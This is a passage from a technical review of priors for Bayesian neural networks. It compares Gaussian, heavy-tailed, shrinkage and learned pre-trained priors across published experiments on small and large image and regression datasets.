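Here d(j, k) is the distance between two positions in the filter, and σ and λ are both 1. Adjacent weights have a correlation of 0.37, and weights in opposite corners have a correlation of 0.06. The filter's response to an even patch has 2.8 times the variance it would have with independent weights, and its response to a checkerboard has roughly half. The EmpCov prior also favors smooth patterns, but its correlations come from the covariance of the images.

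### What trained weights look like

Fortuin and colleagues chose these priors by examining the weights of ordinary trained networks. They trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on MNIST, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They left out weight decay so that no pattern in the weights would come from a prior.

In both MNIST networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. The ResNet's weights were somewhat heavy-tailed in the early layers and nearly Gaussian in the later ones. Neighbouring weights in the convolutional filters were strongly correlated, and in the ResNet this correlation increased with depth. There was no sign of correlation between channels.

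A histogram of trained weights is only indirect evidence about a good prior. Without weight decay, the weights from MNIST's mostly black border pixels stay near their small starting values while others grow. Combining the two groups can produce a sharp peak and long tails even if each group is Gaussian. The weights also came from networks trained on tens of thousands of labelled images, so someone with 50 images can borrow the general shape of the distribution but can't repeat the measurement.

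### Results by architecture

Fortuin and colleagues then used the priors in Bayesian networks, with stochastic-gradient sampling and five separate chains for each setting. The best prior depended on the architecture:

| Network | Data | Best priors | Difference at T = 1 | Cold posterior effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Laplace and Student-t | Considerable gain in accuracy and NLL over the Gaussian | Disappeared or reversed with heavy tails |
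| Small convolutional | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian and correlated Gaussian | Very small | Present with these two priors, absent with heavy tails |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Correlated Gaussian | Small, but larger at lower temperatures | Slightly stronger with correlation |

Choosing a prior that resembles trained weights does not always help. The trained weights of the convolutional networks were also heavy-tailed, but heavy-tailed priors did no better than Gaussian priors at T = 1 and did worse at lower temperatures. Even in the fully connected networks, better accuracy did not always come with better calibration. On rotated digits, calibration was worse with the heavy-tailed priors than with the Gaussian.

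The ranking of the priors stayed the same when Fortuin and colleagues multiplied or divided the prior variance by four. This makes it less likely that the heavy-tailed priors performed better only because the Gaussian had the wrong scale.

The ResNet comparison is less certain because its chains were less consistent with one another than those of the smaller networks, and because the main runs used data augmentation, which strengthened the cold posterior effect.

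All the image experiments used full training sets. The closest test on small data is a set of regression problems from the UCI repository, some with only a few hundred examples. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* reports little or no benefit from heavy-tailed priors on these problems. The Laplace prior had the lowest median error on Boston house prices, the Gaussian on yacht resistance and the Student-t on concrete strength. But the chains had not converged, so the rankings are unreliable. Fortuin and colleagues don't expect any prior to be best for every architecture and task. They released a software library for trying different priors, described in *BNNpriors* (2021).

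### Why performance can look insensitive to the variance

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to test a range of Gaussian prior variances on CIFAR-10 and on the IMDB film reviews. Very small variances hurt performance, but performance changed little across a wide range of larger ones. Every variance they tried gave better results than ordinary training. They ran one short chain of 40 samples for each variance and used 40,960 of the CIFAR-10 images.

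Izmailov and colleagues suggest that predictions hardly change at larger prior variances because nearly all the sampled networks already give probabilities close to 0 or 1, not because the data have overwhelmed the prior. A large prior variance implies a strong belief that the true classifier makes confident predictions. The network is flexible enough to fit the training labels while staying confident, so the likelihood does not counteract that belief.

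The averaged prediction can still be well calibrated because the sampled networks make different predictions. For some CIFAR-10 test images, the chain alternated between networks that gave the correct label a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0. On this account, the prior's bias toward confident predictions persists after training on 40,960 images, and averaging limits its effect on calibration.

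The normalisation layers in the ResNet probably also contribute. They rescale each filter's output, so making all of a filter's weights larger has little effect on the function. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the curve was also fairly flat for the film-review network.

A flat curve on a large dataset doesn't guarantee a flat curve on a small one. Consider a classifier with one weight w. Its input is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and it gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If every training label is correct, the MAP estimate gives these probabilities for the correct class:

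| Training examples | Prior variance 0.01 | Prior variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 50,000 | 0.991 | 0.9998 |

With 50 examples, the narrow prior keeps the predicted probability close to 0.5, and changing the variance shifts the NLL by 0.53. With 50,000 examples, the same change shifts the NLL by only 0.009. Someone who tested both variances on the large set might reasonably conclude that either would work, and then choose badly for the small set.

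Izmailov and colleagues also compared prior shapes on the film reviews. A Gaussian prior gave 86.6% accuracy and an NLL of 0.311, a mixture of two Gaussians gave 86.3% and 0.317, and a logistic prior, whose tails resemble a Laplace distribution's, gave 86.9% and 0.304. These differences are small, and each result came from a single chain.

### Four priors on small datasets

Silvestro and Andermann worked with much less data. They tested fully connected networks on wine chemistry, influenza gene sequences, synthetic data and MNIST. For MNIST, they trained on 500 images from five digit classes and used the other five classes to test whether the network could recognise digits as unfamiliar. They repeated this ten times with different classes.

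They concluded that each dataset had a different best prior. This describes the results for unfamiliar classes better than it describes accuracy. All four priors were 100% accurate on the wine and influenza data, and the standard normal was the most accurate on the other two:

| Prior | Variance | Accuracy, synthetic data | Accuracy, MNIST | Unfamiliar synthetic examples labelled confidently | Unfamiliar digits labelled confidently |
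|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| Laplace | 2 | 89.0% | 92.4% | 14.8% | 6.1% |
| Cauchy, cut off at ±5 | 2.6 | 88.3% | 92.3% | 13.3% | 5.7% |
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | 8.3 | 86.3% | 91.4% | 22.8% | 9.8% |

A label is confident if its posterior probability is above 0.95. Every confident label given to an example from an unfamiliar class is wrong, so lower values are better in the last two columns. The choice of prior changed MNIST accuracy by less than two percentage points but doubled the rate of confident mistakes on unfamiliar digits, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect.

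The priors differ in variance as well as shape, and on both datasets accuracy falls as variance rises. The apparent effect of shape may therefore be mostly an effect of scale. A fair comparison would have required tuning each prior's scale separately.

Some of the differences are also too small to support a ranking. On the wine data, the rate of confident mistakes ranged from 4.2% to 8.3%, but the unfamiliar class had only 48 wines, so these rates correspond to two and four wines.

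Silvestro and Andermann also found that all four priors favoured some influenza types over others before training. They suggest correcting for this with a Bayes factor, the posterior odds of a label divided by its prior odds. For a label with a posterior probability of 0.93, the Bayes factor is 53 if the prior probability was 0.20 and 252 if it was 0.05. The second is larger because the data moved the prediction further.

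On MNIST with the normal prior, requiring a Bayes factor above 150 instead of a posterior probability above 0.95 cut confident mistakes on unfamiliar digits from 4.7% to 2.5%. It also reduced the share of familiar digits that the network labelled correctly and confidently from 49.0% to 39.4%.

### Prior family compared with inference method

In a much broader comparison, Cheng and colleagues tested Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors with seven approximate inference methods, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. They used small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. For every combination, they tuned the learning rate and batch size and then ran three random seeds.

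Bayes by Backprop and IVON are forms of mean-field variational inference. A third method is a Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear around its MAP estimate. The other four methods each train a group of networks together and push apart either their weights (in two methods) or their predictions (in the other two), so that the networks don't all settle on the same solution.

| Inference method | Effect of lowering the temperature | Performance |
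|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | Strong improvement | Weakest, even at its best temperatures |
| Laplace approximation | Varied | Good NLL, poor ECE |
| Networks with weights pushed apart | Little | Often as good as ordinary training or better |
| Networks with predictions pushed apart | Some improvement | Often as good as ordinary training or better |

For a given method and dataset, changing the prior had little effect on accuracy at any temperature. It changed NLL and calibration somewhat in a few cases, most clearly for one of the group methods on Fashion-MNIST, but the differences between inference methods were much larger. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first and tune the temperature on validation data before spending much effort on simple prior families.

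This is good advice for the conditions they tested, but those conditions make it hard for a prior to matter. They never varied the training set size or the scale of each prior, so the study doesn't test whether the prior matters more when data are scarce, and it provides little evidence about which variance to choose. They say that the results don't show priors to be unimportant, and that structured or learned priors might behave differently.

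The inference methods may also have hidden differences between the priors. A mean-field approximation gives every weight a Gaussian posterior, even if the prior has heavy tails and the data provide no information about the weight. At very low temperatures, nearly all the posterior probability is close to a peak, so the priors act only as different penalties on the weights. In Fortuin and colleagues' study, the prior affected the ResNet's results under stochastic-gradient sampling but had little effect under mean-field variational inference.

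### Shrinkage priors

A shrinkage prior suits problems in which a few inputs matter and most don't. The best known is the horseshoe prior, which gives each weight its own variance:

wⱼ ~ N(0, τ²λⱼ²)

The global scale τ controls the size of all the weights, and the local scale λⱼ lets a particular weight be large. Both have half-Cauchy priors, meaning the positive half of a Cauchy distribution. Most weights end up close to zero, while a few are barely shrunk.

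In the earlier regression example, suppose that setting every λⱼ to 1, which gives a Gaussian prior, makes the data's share in each weight one half, so that every weight is shrunk by half. With half-Cauchy local scales, the average share is still one half, but about 41% of the weights have a share below 0.1 or above 0.9. The horseshoe therefore tends to shrink a weight almost to zero or leave it almost unchanged.

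Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, make the inputs to each hidden unit compete. For the weight from input k to unit j, their prior is

wⱼₖ ~ N(0, τ²λⱼ²ξⱼₖ), where ξⱼ₁ + ξⱼ₂ + … + ξⱼₚ = 1

Each unit has a total variance of τ²λⱼ², and fractions ξⱼₖ drawn from a Dirichlet distribution divide it among the p inputs. A small Dirichlet parameter gives most of the variance to a few inputs, and a large one divides it almost evenly. The Dirichlet horseshoe uses a half-Cauchy distribution for λⱼ, and the Dirichlet Student-t uses a half-Student-t, which has lighter tails.

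Arnstad and colleagues tested the priors at several training-set sizes, using HMC on networks with one hidden layer of 16 units. In the main simulation, only five of the ten inputs affected the output. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error, averaged over five datasets of each size.

| Prior | 100 examples | 200 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.60 | 1.44 | 1.15 |
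| Horseshoe, with a limit on very large weights | 2.08 | 1.26 | 1.11 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 2.36 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dirichlet Student-t | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.11 |

The experiment varied the sample size directly and sampled the posterior with HMC. The best shrinkage prior's error was 27% lower than the Gaussian's with 100 examples, 14% lower with 200 and 4% lower with 500. The differences among the three shrinkage priors also nearly vanished as the sample grew. We would expect both results if the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

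The size of the gain partly reflects the choice of problem. Half the inputs were irrelevant, which is the kind of problem a shrinkage prior assumes. The shrinkage priors also learn their overall scale from the data, while the isotropic Gaussian's scale is fixed. Tuning the Gaussian's variance at each sample size might therefore have narrowed the gap.

On real data, the pattern was similar but less regular. Arnstad and colleagues predicted the number of rings in abalone shells from eight measurements. With a tenth of the data, the error was 2.92 for the Gaussian prior and 2.48 for the Dirichlet horseshoe. The gap barely changed with a fifth of the data, where the errors were 2.66 and 2.24, but almost closed with all the data, where they were 1.99 and 1.97.

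They also classified breast tumours from 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The shrinkage priors were 96.5% accurate and the Gaussian 93.9%, a difference of three tumours in a test set of 114. The shrinkage priors also had better NLLs, but the Gaussian had the lowest ECE.

None of these experiments used pixels as inputs. Shrinkage makes sense for a list of measurements if some are irrelevant. It is harder to justify for photographs, where the important object can appear anywhere and neighbouring pixels carry similar information. The results support the claim that priors matter more in small samples, but they don't show that a shrinkage prior would help an image classifier.

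### Tail shape can matter less when data are scarce

Research in statistical physics suggests that not every feature of a prior matters most in small samples. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks with one hidden layer, many inputs and a similar number of hidden units. A "teacher" network with random weights labels random Gaussian inputs, and a Bayesian "student" with the same architecture and the correct prior learns from the labelled examples.

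Below a threshold value of n/d², where d is the number of inputs, the student's error depends on the mean and variance of the prior on the first-layer weights but not on its shape. For example, weights that can only be +1 or −1 give about the same error as Gaussian weights with mean zero and variance one. Above the threshold, the error depends on the shape too. Barbier and colleagues derived these results with approximate methods from physics, and simulations with the two-valued weights agreed well with the predictions.

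A student with little data can't identify the teacher's individual weights. It learns only certain combinations of many weights. When many independent weights add up, the details of their individual distributions tend to average out, leaving the mean and variance. With enough data, the student starts to match the teacher's individual weights, and a prior that restricts each one to +1 or −1, for instance, then helps. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extends the analysis to deeper networks and finds that this matching begins in the early layers and spreads to later ones.

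This is compatible with the main argument because the prior still strongly influences predictions when data are scarce. It does so through the functions it makes probable, and in a wide network, very different weight distributions can produce nearly the same distribution over functions. Two priors with the same variance may therefore lead to similar predictions even if both have a large effect, while changing the variance changes which functions are probable and so changes the predictions.

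The theory assumes many inputs and independent weights, so it doesn't contradict the large differences that Arnstad and colleagues found with 100 examples. Their network had only ten inputs, and their priors link the variances of different weights. The theory also doesn't cover correlated filters, whose weights aren't independent, or the Cauchy prior, which has no finite variance.

Applying the theory to images also requires caution, because pixels are far from independent random numbers. Taken literally, the d² threshold for MNIST's 784 pixels is about 615,000 images, so with only 50 the prior's shape wouldn't matter. Even above the threshold, Barbier and colleagues found that standard algorithms can fail to find the better solution or need training time that grows exponentially with d. For a wide network and a few dozen images, a limited number of runs is therefore probably better spent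 comparing prior variances than tail shapes.

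## Learning a prior from a pre-trained network

Someone with only a few labelled images can build a prior from the weights of a network trained on a large collection of other photographs. Those weights contain information about edges, fur and wheels that a simple prior lacks, whatever its variance or tail shape. Early results suggested very large gains on small datasets, but a later comparison with better-tuned baselines found much smaller gains on most datasets.

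### From source posterior to target prior

Bayes' rule can take in data in stages. Let D_S be a large source dataset, such as the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet, and let D_T be the small target dataset. Training on the source gives a posterior:

p(w | D_S) ∝ p(D_S | w) p(w)

This posterior then serves as the prior for the target:

p(w | D_T, D_S) ∝ p(D_T | w) p(w | D_S)

If both datasets come from the same distribution, the result is the same as training on all the data at once. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) points out that learning a prior from data is legitimate as long as the same labelled examples don't also appear in the target likelihood, because they would then count twice.

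A learned prior should help most in directions in weight space that the target images leave undetermined, where it keeps the weights near values learned from the source images.

The exact source posterior is too complicated to store, so Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The source and target tasks also differ. With over a million photographs, the source posterior becomes very narrow, but certainty about the best weights for ImageNet doesn't imply certainty about the best weights for another task. They therefore widen the Gaussian by a factor λ:

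p(w) = N(μ, λΣ)

At λ = 1, the prior is the source posterior. As λ grows, the prior becomes flat and loses the source information.

The one-weight regression from earlier shows the effect. Suppose the source posterior has mean 2 and variance 0.01, while the target data alone would give an estimate of 3. With input and noise variances of 1, the posterior mean is:

| λ | Prior variance | 10 target examples | 1,000 target examples |
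|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.09 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.50 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.91 | 3.00 |

With ten examples, λ largely decides whether the estimate follows the source or the target. With 1,000, it hardly matters.

Multiplying a Gaussian's covariance by λ is equivalent to raising its density to the power 1/λ, so λ acts as a temperature on the prior alone. If nearly all the information in the source posterior comes from the source images, each one counts as 1/λ of an image. At λ = 10,000, ImageNet has the weight of about 128 images. This is a rough guide, because Σ is an approximation and an ImageNet photograph is not equivalent to a target image.

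Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues choose λ using held-out target images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest at an intermediate value and fell much more when λ was too small than when it was too large.

### Starting at μ and centring the prior on μ

Most people use a pre-trained network by fine-tuning it. They start training at μ and continue on the target images, usually with weight decay. This uses the source data to choose a starting point, but the prior is still centred on zero. The methods differ in the penalty they add to the negative log-likelihood of the target labels:

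| Method | Starting point | Penalty on the pre-trained layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | μ | ‖w‖²/(2γ²) |
| Isotropic prior centred on μ | μ | ‖w − μ‖²/(2γ²) |
| Learned mean and covariance | μ | (w − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − μ)/(2λ) |

All three methods give the new final layer a zero-mean Gaussian prior, since the target classes differ from those in the source.

Real training stops long before it finds the weights with the lowest total loss, so the starting point can affect the result even when no solutions tie for lowest. For example, a weight that starts at 2 and has no effect on the target predictions ends at about 1.94 after 6,000 steps with momentum 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate that falls smoothly from 0.01 to zero. Fine-tuning therefore keeps nearly all the source information, even though the prior favours zero. With a weight decay of 0.01 and an initial learning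 rate of 0.1, the weight ends at practically zero.

If a posterior sampler runs long enough, however, its samples no longer depend on where it started. Under a zero-mean prior, it would eventually replace the source values with random ones in directions the data don't determine. Centring the prior on μ prevents this, so the distinction between a prior mean and a starting point should matter more for a Bayesian neural network than for ordinary training.

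### The first results on small target datasets

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-20, trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. They then used a method called SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian). They briefly continued the network's training, recorded its weights at intervals, and used the average of those weights as μ and their spread to estimate Σ. A full covariance matrix for the network's 23 million weights would have about 500 trillion entries, so SWAG instead combines a separate variance for each weight with an estimate of how the weights vary together along a few directions.

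They then trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, either finding a MAP estimate or sampling the posterior with stochastic-gradient HMC. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs, for each number of training images.

| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prior, sampled posterior | 26.2% | 56.9% | 78.4% | 92.2% | 96.0% |
| Learned prior, MAP estimate | 24.1% | 50.7% | 73.2% | 91.1% | 95.8% |
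| Ensemble of fine-tuned networks | 18.7% | 43.0% | 67.7% | 90.6% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 39.0% | 63.2% | 89.1% | 95.6% |
| Zero-mean prior, sampled posterior | 13.9% | 32.0% | 55.1% | 88.4% | 95.6% |

Among single networks, the learned prior beat fine-tuning by 11.7 points with 100 images and 10.0 with 1,000, but by only 0.2 with 50,000. Sampling added another 6.2 points with 100 images and 5.2 with 1,000. The ensemble helped less, probably because its members all started from the same μ and ended up making similar predictions.

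The same methods gave less uniform gains on three other datasets, including Oxford Flowers, which has 102 kinds of flower, and Oxford-IIIT Pets, which has 37 breeds of cat and dog.

| Dataset | Training images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learned prior, MAP | Learned prior, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 26.8% | 30.3% | 36.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 54.5% | 58.9% | 62.7% |
| Oxford Flowers | 100 | 34.0% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
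| Oxford Flowers | 1,000 | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 100 | 44.3% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 1,000 | 75.0% | 76.1% | 78.6% |

Sampling always helped, but on Flowers it added at most one point. The gains from sampling may not all come from the ordinary Bayesian posterior, because Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues chose the sampler's temperature from eight values between 1 and 0.00000001. They also trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, which can make lower temperatures work better.

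Learning the prior takes about as much computation as 30 passes of pre-training, but it only has to be done once. A MAP estimate then takes no more computation than fine-tuning. Sampling took five times as much training, and averaging ten sampled networks multiplies the computation for each prediction by ten.

### Retuning every method at every size

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, set out to test whether these gains would carry over to medical images, but found that ordinary fine-tuning worked far better than Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had reported. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it averaged 80.9% accuracy, ranging from about 78% to 82% across three training sets. Harvey and colleagues give the earlier figure as about 64% (63.2% in the table above). They also cite an experiment by Kaplun and colleagues in which a similar network reached nearly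 80%.

Every method used the same pre-trained ResNet-50 and started from the same μ, so only the prior differed. For each training set, a fifth of the images were held out to choose the settings with the lowest NLL, and each method was then retrained on the full set. The comparison used MAP estimates on five datasets, including FGVC-Aircraft (100 types of aircraft) and HAM10000 (skin lesions, sorted into four classes for this comparison).

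The table gives average test accuracy over three training sets. For HAM10000, it gives AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random image from a class above a random image from outside that class.

| Dataset | Training images (per class) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Isotropic prior centred on μ | Learned covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 (1) | 22.0% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 (10) | 56.2% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
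| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (100) | 80.9% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 (1,000) | 93.4% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 (5,000) | 96.8% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 (1) | 31.1% | 19.2% | 28.8% |
| Oxford Flowers | 510 (5) | 78.9% | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 (10) | 87.9% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 (1) | 17.3% | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 370 (10) | 54.8% | 55.5% | 57.4% |
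| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 3,441 (93) | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 (1) | 2.6% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 500 (5) | 22.5% | 25.9% | 24.5% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 1,000 (10) | 40.6% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 5,000 (50) | 85.7% | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| HAM10000 | 100 | 78.1% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| HAM10000 | 1,000 | 85.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

Harvey and colleagues report that, with 5 to 300 training images per class, learned priors gave negligible or negative gains on Flowers and HAM10000 and gains of 1.5 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and Pets. The gain on Aircraft exceeded 8 points, but only with 1,000 training images. It was about 3 points with 500 images and disappeared with 5,000.

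Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy ranged from 53.0% to 59.9% for fine-tuning and from 56.4% to 60.6% for the learned covariance. With 1,000 images, the ranges did not overlap, and negative log-likelihood (NLL) fell from 0.71 for fine-tuning to 0.58 for the learned covariance. On Aircraft with 1,000 images, both learned priors reduced NLL from 2.46 to about 2.0.

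With one image per class, the learned priors did worse than fine-tuning on three of the four datasets tested at that size. This is compatible with the prior mattering most when data are scarcest, because a prior can do harm if its strength is poorly tuned, and tuning was close to impossible here. With ten images, the fifth held out for tuning was only two, and their classes had no training images left. Settings had to be chosen using those two images, from 240 combinations for the learned-covariance method and 24 for the other methods. In the ten-image CIFAR-10 runs, all three methods had a worse average NLL than the 2.303 that uniform guessing would give.

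### Two errors in the original code

Harvey and colleagues also corrected two mistakes in the earlier code. The first affected the covariance. SWAG stores the correlated part of Σ as a matrix Q multiplied by its own transpose. To multiply that part by λ, one has to multiply Q by √λ. The code multiplied Q by λ, so the covariance became

(λ/2)Σ_diag + (λ²/2)Σ_low-rank

instead of (λ/2)Σ_diag + (λ/2)Σ_low-rank. At λ = 100, the prior's standard deviation from the correlated part was ten times too large. Changing λ therefore altered the shape of the prior as well as its width.

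The second mistake was applying two priors to the same weights. The paper describes a zero-mean Gaussian prior only for newly added layers, but the code applied weight decay to every weight, including those that already had the learned prior. Multiplying two Gaussian priors gives another Gaussian whose mean lies between theirs. For example, if a weight has a learned prior of N(2, 1) and weight decay equivalent to N(0, 1), its combined prior is N(1, 0.5). This is narrower than either prior and its mean is halfway back to zero, which partly defeats the purpose of learning μ.

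Both mistakes affected the learned prior, so neither can explain the weak fine-tuning results. Harvey and colleagues' best guess is that they tuned the baseline more thoroughly, but they couldn't reproduce the earlier tuning or the exact training subsets from the original code. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose between the two studies by 10 points for the learned-covariance MAP estimate and by almost 18 for fine-tuning, so the gap between the methods shrank from 10 points to 2.6.

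Harvey and colleagues also questioned Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' suggestion that the gains arise because a learned prior brings the minimum of the training loss closer to the minimum of the test loss. They tested this on three CIFAR-10 training sets of 1,000 images. The learned prior ended closer to a good solution for one, about equally close for another and further away for the third. They looked only along straight lines between solutions, which can miss a lot in a space with 23 million dimensions, but the results give the explanation little support.

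### What a MAP comparison leaves untested

Harvey and colleagues compared only MAP estimates, so they didn't measure the extra gain from sampling. Their fine-tuned network reached 80.9% accuracy with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.4% for the earlier sampled posterior, but sampling might also have improved with the corrected code and better tuning. They suggest comparing sampling with a well-tuned ensemble.

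A MAP comparison may also understate the value of the learned covariance. If the target images don't determine a weight and the prior makes it independent of the others, its MAP estimate is the prior mean μ, whatever the prior variance. Posterior samples of the weight do depend on that variance, as they did for the weight from a black pixel. So the similar accuracy of the isotropic and learned-covariance priors under MAP doesn't show that they would perform similarly with posterior sampling.

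Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that a prior with the learned covariance outperformed an isotropic prior with the same mean on CIFAR-100, across the training-set sizes they tested. They also shifted the pre-trained weights and found that CIFAR-10 test loss rose much less along the five main directions of the learned covariance than along random directions. The covariance therefore seems to identify weight changes that do little damage on a new task.

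Harvey and colleagues recommend ordinary fine-tuning or an isotropic prior centred on μ for MAP estimation, since both are simple and do about as well as the learned covariance. All their results come from one ResNet-50 and one source dataset, so a larger pre-trained model, or a source closer to the target, might give different gains.

### A prior for individual filters

A learned prior doesn't have to describe a whole network. Atanov, Ashukha and colleagues (2018), in *The Deep Weight Prior*, learned what trained convolutional filters tend to look like. They trained several networks on a source dataset, collected the filters from each layer and discarded those with very small weights. They then trained a variational autoencoder on the filters. Its decoder turns a short list of random numbers, z, into a filter, which gives the prior

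p(w) = ∫ p(w | z) p(z) dz

For a 7×7 filter, z has only two numbers, so the 49 weights must vary together in a few learned ways. The integral has no simple formula, so the mean-field variational inference used a bound on it.

The prior for MNIST was learned from NotMNIST, a set of greyscale letters, and the prior for CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. With 50 to 1,000 MNIST images and 50 to 500 CIFAR-10 images, the learned priors gave better average accuracy than a standard normal prior or a log-uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of a weight's size. The gap widened as the training set shrank. But on CIFAR-10, every method stayed below 40% accuracy.

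The prior treats each filter independently, so it describes plausible filters but not how filters in different layers work together. A Gaussian centred on μ preserves the original network's arrangement of filters. This may help more when the tasks are similar, but this prior requires the new network to have the same architecture.

### Using curvature to set the covariance

Schnaus, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, used a Laplace approximation instead of SWAG. Let F_S and F_T be the approximate curvatures of the negative log-likelihood on the source and target data. The inverse covariances, before any rescaling, are

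prior: F_S + γI
posterior: F_T + F_S + γI

Here γ is the weight decay used when training on the source images. The prior holds the weights in place along directions where F_S is large and lets the target images move them easily where F_S is small. To make this practical for a large network, the method approximates each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices that still describe correlations between weights in the layer.

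In a small experiment, a network with a prior learned from MNIST classified random subsets of NotMNIST. It needed about a tenth as many images as networks with isotropic priors to reach the same accuracy. The advantage disappeared when weight decay was strong and the temperature was low. Strong weight decay makes γI dominate F_S, so the learned prior becomes almost isotropic.

They also learned a ResNet-50 prior from ImageNet and tested it on eight datasets, with up to 25 images per class. On average, it often had better accuracy and calibration than an isotropic prior, an ensemble and an ordinary network. But the isotropic prior did better on images of colorectal tissue, and an ordinary network did better on some measures for Oxford-IIIT Pets. Medical images are much less like ImageNet photographs than pet photographs are, but the Pets result shows that this difference can't fully explain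 where the learned prior did worse.

These experiments searched temperatures between 10⁻²⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰, so they don't show how the learned prior performs at T = 1. With the learned prior, the best temperature was closer to 1 in the small NotMNIST experiment, but transferring from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 improved accuracy without consistently reducing the cold posterior effect.

### Learning from many datasets

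Using several related source datasets instead of one can show how much the weights should vary from task to task, as well as which weights worked for each task. *Deep Prior* (2017) proposed an early version of this idea, in which a shared generator produces the weights for each task. Learning the generator from earlier tasks let the method adapt to new ones with very few examples.

In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) learn a Gaussian prior over the weights from a collection of datasets. A second network uses each labelled example to estimate what the hidden units should output for it. Each layer then becomes a linear regression whose posterior, given the earlier layers, can be computed exactly. Training adjusts both the prior and the second network so that the model predicts held-out examples well across all the datasets.

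They then used the learned priors with several inference methods, including mean-field variational inference, SWAG and HMC. They tested the networks on three kinds of artificial function and on predicting rainfall over Switzerland without any observations from there. The learned prior nearly always gave better predictions than a standard Gaussian, but large differences between inference methods remained. These results support Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that learned priors might behave differently from simple ones.

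A learned prior can also overfit if there are too few source datasets. Rochussen and Fortuin learned a prior from two datasets, measurements of male and female abalone, and used it to predict the age of infant abalone. Learning the whole prior led to overfitting, and the best results came from learning 80% of it and leaving the rest as a standard Gaussian. With ten datasets of gene activity in different groups of cells, learning half of the prior worked best. Fixing part of the prior has a similar purpose to increasing λ, since both limit how much the model relies on the source.

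They didn't test image classification. Their closest experiment treated each MNIST digit as a separate dataset of pixel positions and brightness values, and the learned prior generated many recognisable digits. This shows that a Gaussian over weights can describe complicated functions, but not that it would help classify 50 photographs. Many people with a small image dataset also lack a collection of related datasets to learn a prior from.

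### Separating the prior from the extra data

A learned prior brings in extra data, so comparing it with a zero-mean prior doesn't show how well the method uses those data. In Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sampling was 78.4% accurate with a prior learned from ImageNet and 55.1% accurate with a zero-mean prior and a network trained from scratch. Most of that 23-point gap probably comes from the ImageNet information, because Harvey and colleagues reached 80.9% by fine-tuning the same pre-trained network without a learned prior.

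The extra information is a good reason for practitioners to use a learned prior. But testing whether the prior uses that information well requires giving every method the same source data and changing one thing at a time.

Harvey and colleagues' comparison separates the effect of the prior's centre from that of its covariance for MAP estimates. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, moving the centre of an isotropic prior from zero to μ added 1.0 point, and replacing the isotropic covariance with the learned one added another 1.6. On Aircraft with 1,000 images, moving the centre added 10.7 points, and the learned covariance then took away 0.4. Either change can therefore provide most of the benefit, depending on the dataset.

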